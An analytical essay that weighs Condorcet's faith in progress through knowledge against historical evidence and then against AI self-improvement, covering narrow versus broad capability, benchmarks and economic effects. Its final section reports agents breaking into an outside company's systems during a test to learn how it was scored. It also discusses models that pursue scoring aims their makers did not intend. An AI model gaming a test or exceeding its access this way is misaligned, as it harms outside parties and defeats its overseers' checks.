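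He gave several arguments that truth leads to virtue. He believed that most harmful acts come from people mistaking their own interest, which knowledge corrects, and that prosperity disposes people to kindness and justice. He also thought that every vice and crime has its first cause in a country's laws, institutions and prejudices. He expected a better science of politics to produce laws that align each person's interest with everyone's, making it easy to behave well.

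The argument about laws is the strongest because it doesn't require people to become any wiser or kinder. But somebody has to pass the laws, and the people who profit from bad ones may understand them well, as a Liverpool slave trader of the 1790s understood that he made his income from a trade the law allowed.

### Rousseau's objection and the Terror

Rousseau, in *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality Among Men*, agreed that perfectibility is "almost unlimited", but suspected that it was the source of all human misfortunes and in time makes man "a tyrant both over himself and over nature". He put this conditionally, writing that it would be melancholy to have to admit it.

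Rousseau reasoned that people can only desire what they have some idea of, so their wants grow with their knowledge. In his account, a savage wants food, sex and sleep, and can usually get them. Each discovery gives people something else to want, so knowledge can increase for centuries without making anyone more satisfied. He added that people who rely on tools lose their strength, and that civilised habits cause more diseases than medicine can cure.

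Rousseau offered little evidence. He proposed to begin by "laying facts aside" and called his reasoning hypothetical. He asked one factual question, whether people live shorter lives where medicine is neglected. In 1755, when doctors could cure very little, the answer may well have been no, but the later rise in life expectancy showed that he was wrong. His point about wants is harder to refute, because people can live longer without being more contented.

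Malthus used a more recent example, the Terror, during which the French revolutionary government executed thousands of people. Condorcet wrote his book in that period, and Malthus remarked that every day's experience was contradicting the book's principles. He thought the "fear, cruelty, malice, revenge" in France would have disgraced the most savage nation in the most barbarous age.

Condorcet could have replied that most French people had little schooling, and that he had expected some revolutions to turn violent, but the men who ran the Terror were educated. Maximilien Robespierre, the best known of them, was a lawyer who had won a scholarship to one of the best schools in Paris. Germany in 1933 is an even harder case for Condorcet. Nearly all Germans could read, and German scientists had won more Nobel prizes than those of any other country, yet the Nazi state went on to murder six million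 Jews with the help of many doctors, lawyers and engineers.

Cases like these are enough to refute an unbreakable chain. They don't refute a looser claim, that growing knowledge makes other improvements more likely.

### Nine forecasts

Condorcet made enough specific forecasts for us to test the looser claim. He gave hardly any dates, so the table counts delays from 1795, when his book came out.

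| Forecast | What happened | Delay | What it took besides knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of the Americas | Haiti in 1804, most of Latin America by 1825, much of the Caribbean after 1960 | About 30 years for most of Latin America | Wars of independence, Napoleon's invasion of Spain |
| End of the slave trade | Britain banned it in 1807, and the Atlantic trade ended in the 1860s | About 70 years | Campaigns, slave revolts, naval patrols |
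| Equal rights for women | Women won the vote in New Zealand in 1893, France in 1944 and Switzerland in 1971 | 100 to 175 years, and unfinished | Organised campaigns, two world wars |
| Social insurance | Germany from 1883, Britain from 1908, the United States from 1935; about half the world now has some cover | About 90 years, and unfinished | Taxes, governments' fear of socialism |
| Universal schooling | Compulsory in France from 1882; more than 250 million children worldwide are still out of school | About 90 years, and unfinished | Public money, states that wanted loyal citizens |
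| End of epidemic disease | Smallpox had gone by 1980, but Covid-19 killed millions from 2020 | Not yet | Sewers, clean water, vaccination campaigns |
| End of war | Two world wars and many smaller ones since | Not yet | Alliances and the United Nations, with limited success |
| Decline of religion | Steep in western Europe; about three quarters of the world's people still identify with a religion | Partial | Uncertain |
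| Levelling of fortunes | The richest tenth's share of French wealth fell from about 85% in 1910 to under 60% | Over 120 years, and partial | Wars, inflation, taxes on the rich |

Condorcet's predictions have a respectable record for a man in hiding, and a much better one than you would expect from Malthus's comments. Only his prediction that war would end looks like a complete failure, though he was also badly wrong to expect the "speedy" downfall of religion outside Europe.

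Even the predictions he got right often came true in ways he hadn't expected. He thought planting sugar in Africa would end the slave trade. But ships carried about another three million Africans across the Atlantic after Britain banned the trade, and it stopped only when governments enforced the law. He expected fortunes to level out once the state stopped interfering with commerce, but French fortunes became more equal mainly after two wars and much heavier taxes. The income gap between countries widened until the late twentieth century.

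Smallpox comes closest to a case where knowledge was enough. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, a year after Condorcet's book appeared, yet the disease was still killing around two million people a year in the mid-1960s. The World Health Organization began an intensive campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. A vaccine that could survive tropical heat and a simpler needle helped. But for most of the 170 years between Jenner's test and the campaign, doctors knew how to prevent the disease, and poor countries lacked the money and organisation to do it.

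Social insurance did improve through knowledge from another field. Condorcet credited the mathematics of probability, which lets a fund work out what it must collect to pay its pensions. Small funds of this kind already existed. Robert Wallace, who later wrote about overpopulation, helped set one up in 1744 for the widows of Scottish clergymen. Still, a national scheme came only when Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, wanted to draw workers away from the socialists. Malthus had predicted that these schemes would be "absolutely nugatory" in practice, but rich countries now spend about a fifth of their national income on public social programmes, and most adults there still work.

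Most of the forecasts in the table that came true required some knowledge, but none came true through knowledge alone. Knowledge can also hinder other kinds of progress. Fritz Haber, whose process for making ammonia helps to feed billions of people, directed the first large chlorine gas attack in 1915, and German factories used ammonia from his process to make explosives.

### A loop that needs only one skill

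Similarly, AI models might become extremely good at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues analyse this possibility by distinguishing narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which helps to produce goods and services.

The feedback loop in AI self-improvement uses only the narrow kind of progress, so it can run whether or not the same models can manage a warehouse or negotiate a lease. Progress in algorithms can therefore accelerate without a noticeable effect on the economy.

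Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on how much of each improvement gets through to it. Let *E* be the elasticity that has to exceed 1 for algorithmic efficiency *A* to accelerate on its own. Let *p* be the percentage by which broad capability rises when *A* rises by 1%. The growth rate of broad capability is then *p* times the growth rate of *A*, and it speeds up only if

*E* + d log *p* / d log *A* > 1.

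The second term measures how *p* itself changes as algorithms improve. If *p* is constant, the term is zero, and broad capability accelerates whenever algorithms do, even if *p* is very small. A weak connection between the two abilities would therefore not prevent a broad acceleration unless it got weaker as algorithms improved.

Suppose *E* is 1.2 and each growth rate in the table starts at 1. For the last column, suppose also that *p* falls by 0.3% whenever *A* rises by 1%.

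| Doublings of efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Broad growth rate, constant *p* | Broad growth rate, falling *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 0.25 |

In the last column, broad capability also has a ceiling. If *p* starts at 0.5, broad capability never gets past about 5.3 times its starting level, however good the algorithms become.

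Cunningham and colleagues think *p* might fall because of a shortage of data. They expect rapid progress mainly in programming, games and mathematics, where results are easy to check, and slow progress in messier fields. For example, nobody can supply millions of quick, reliable verdicts on whether a manager handled a dispute well. They admit that dividing abilities into just two kinds is a strong simplification.

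### Uneven progress in 2026

Mathematics has fitted this pattern very well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture is a central problem about how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solution. The Riemann hypothesis, until then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI in November. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to rewrite it so that a computer can check every step.

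Results are weaker on ordinary paid work, though improving fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in Anthropic's own tests. The previous version, two months older, had scored 17.9%, and the best agent scored only 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. These gains make it hard to argue that progress is confined to mathematics and code.

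Epoch AI tried a similar test on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Work of that quality may still save no time if a colleague has to find and fix the rest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six newer models, none of which met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

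AI abilities are uneven even across fields where work is easy to check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record on mathematics benchmarks but was behind an older Anthropic model in software engineering. This matters for the feedback loop because AI research involves much more software engineering than proving famous theorems.

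The writer and business professor Ethan Mollick calls the result "Jagged AGI". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies but is still well behind people in some important areas. His definition also leaves out most jobs, since computer work is only part of them.

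AI's measured effects on the economy are small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He described the signs of productivity gains as "debatable and not large". In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

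These figures are poor evidence that broad capability is lagging, because slow adoption would produce the same figures. They may also miss some of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which the payment people wanted for giving up chatbots implied that chatbots are worth much more to them than AI firms earn from the product. The Remote Labor Index is a better test because it measures what models can do, regardless of how widely they are used.

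### Whether skill spreads

The main reply to the narrow story is that skill in one field can spread to others. For example, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. A system with this algorithm would no longer need millions of verdicts to learn a messy job. In the model, *p* would jump after years of falling, and narrow progress would quickly become broad.

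The mathematics of probability spread in roughly this way, from games of chance to pensions. But the example also suggests that spillovers can be slow. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out the basic theory in 1654, 90 years before the Scottish widows' fund.

The reply also has a weak point, because discovering an algorithm that learns from few examples may itself require research taste or vision, which are hard to check and therefore hard to train. If so, a narrow loop would keep producing narrow improvements, and people would have to make the discovery that could broaden it.

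The rise in the Remote Labor Index is consistent with spillover, but companies may have trained their models on work resembling freelance projects. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing models on messy jobs that no company has trained for. If scores on those jobs rise along with scores in mathematics, skill is spreading between fields without targeted training. If they rise only after a company collects data for each job, broad progress will require time and money in every new field, as schooling and vaccination did in every new country.

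### Ability and conduct

Condorcet's last link, from truth to virtue, needs separate treatment because a model could become good at every kind of work and still pursue aims its makers never intended. Greater ability could help it achieve its aims more effectively, even if they were bad.

Greater ability has not made models reliable in their aims so far. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of about 700 OpenAI agents that had taken part in breaking into an outside company's systems during a test the month before. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Weaker agents could hardly have done this, so ability made the misconduct possible. One incident can't show whether more capable models misbehave more often, but it does show that ability alone doesn't prevent misconduct.

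Condorcet's argument from mistaken interest applies poorly to AI models. He thought people who harm others have usually misjudged their own interest and will stop once they understand it. But if training has given a model the aim of scoring well, more knowledge will help it do so, whether or not its makers wanted that. Godwin had encountered a human version of this problem by 1800, when he conceded that feeling, rather than judgment, moves people to act.

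His argument about laws and institutions is more useful. It implies that people who want better conduct should change the arrangements that reward bad conduct rather than wait for knowledge to improve it. For AI, those arrangements include what training rewards, what access a model has and who checks its work. They take time to get right, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden gains in capability would leave less time. Research on conduct may also fall on the slow side of their division, since checking that an algorithm runs faster is much easier than checking that a model will behave well when nobody is watching.
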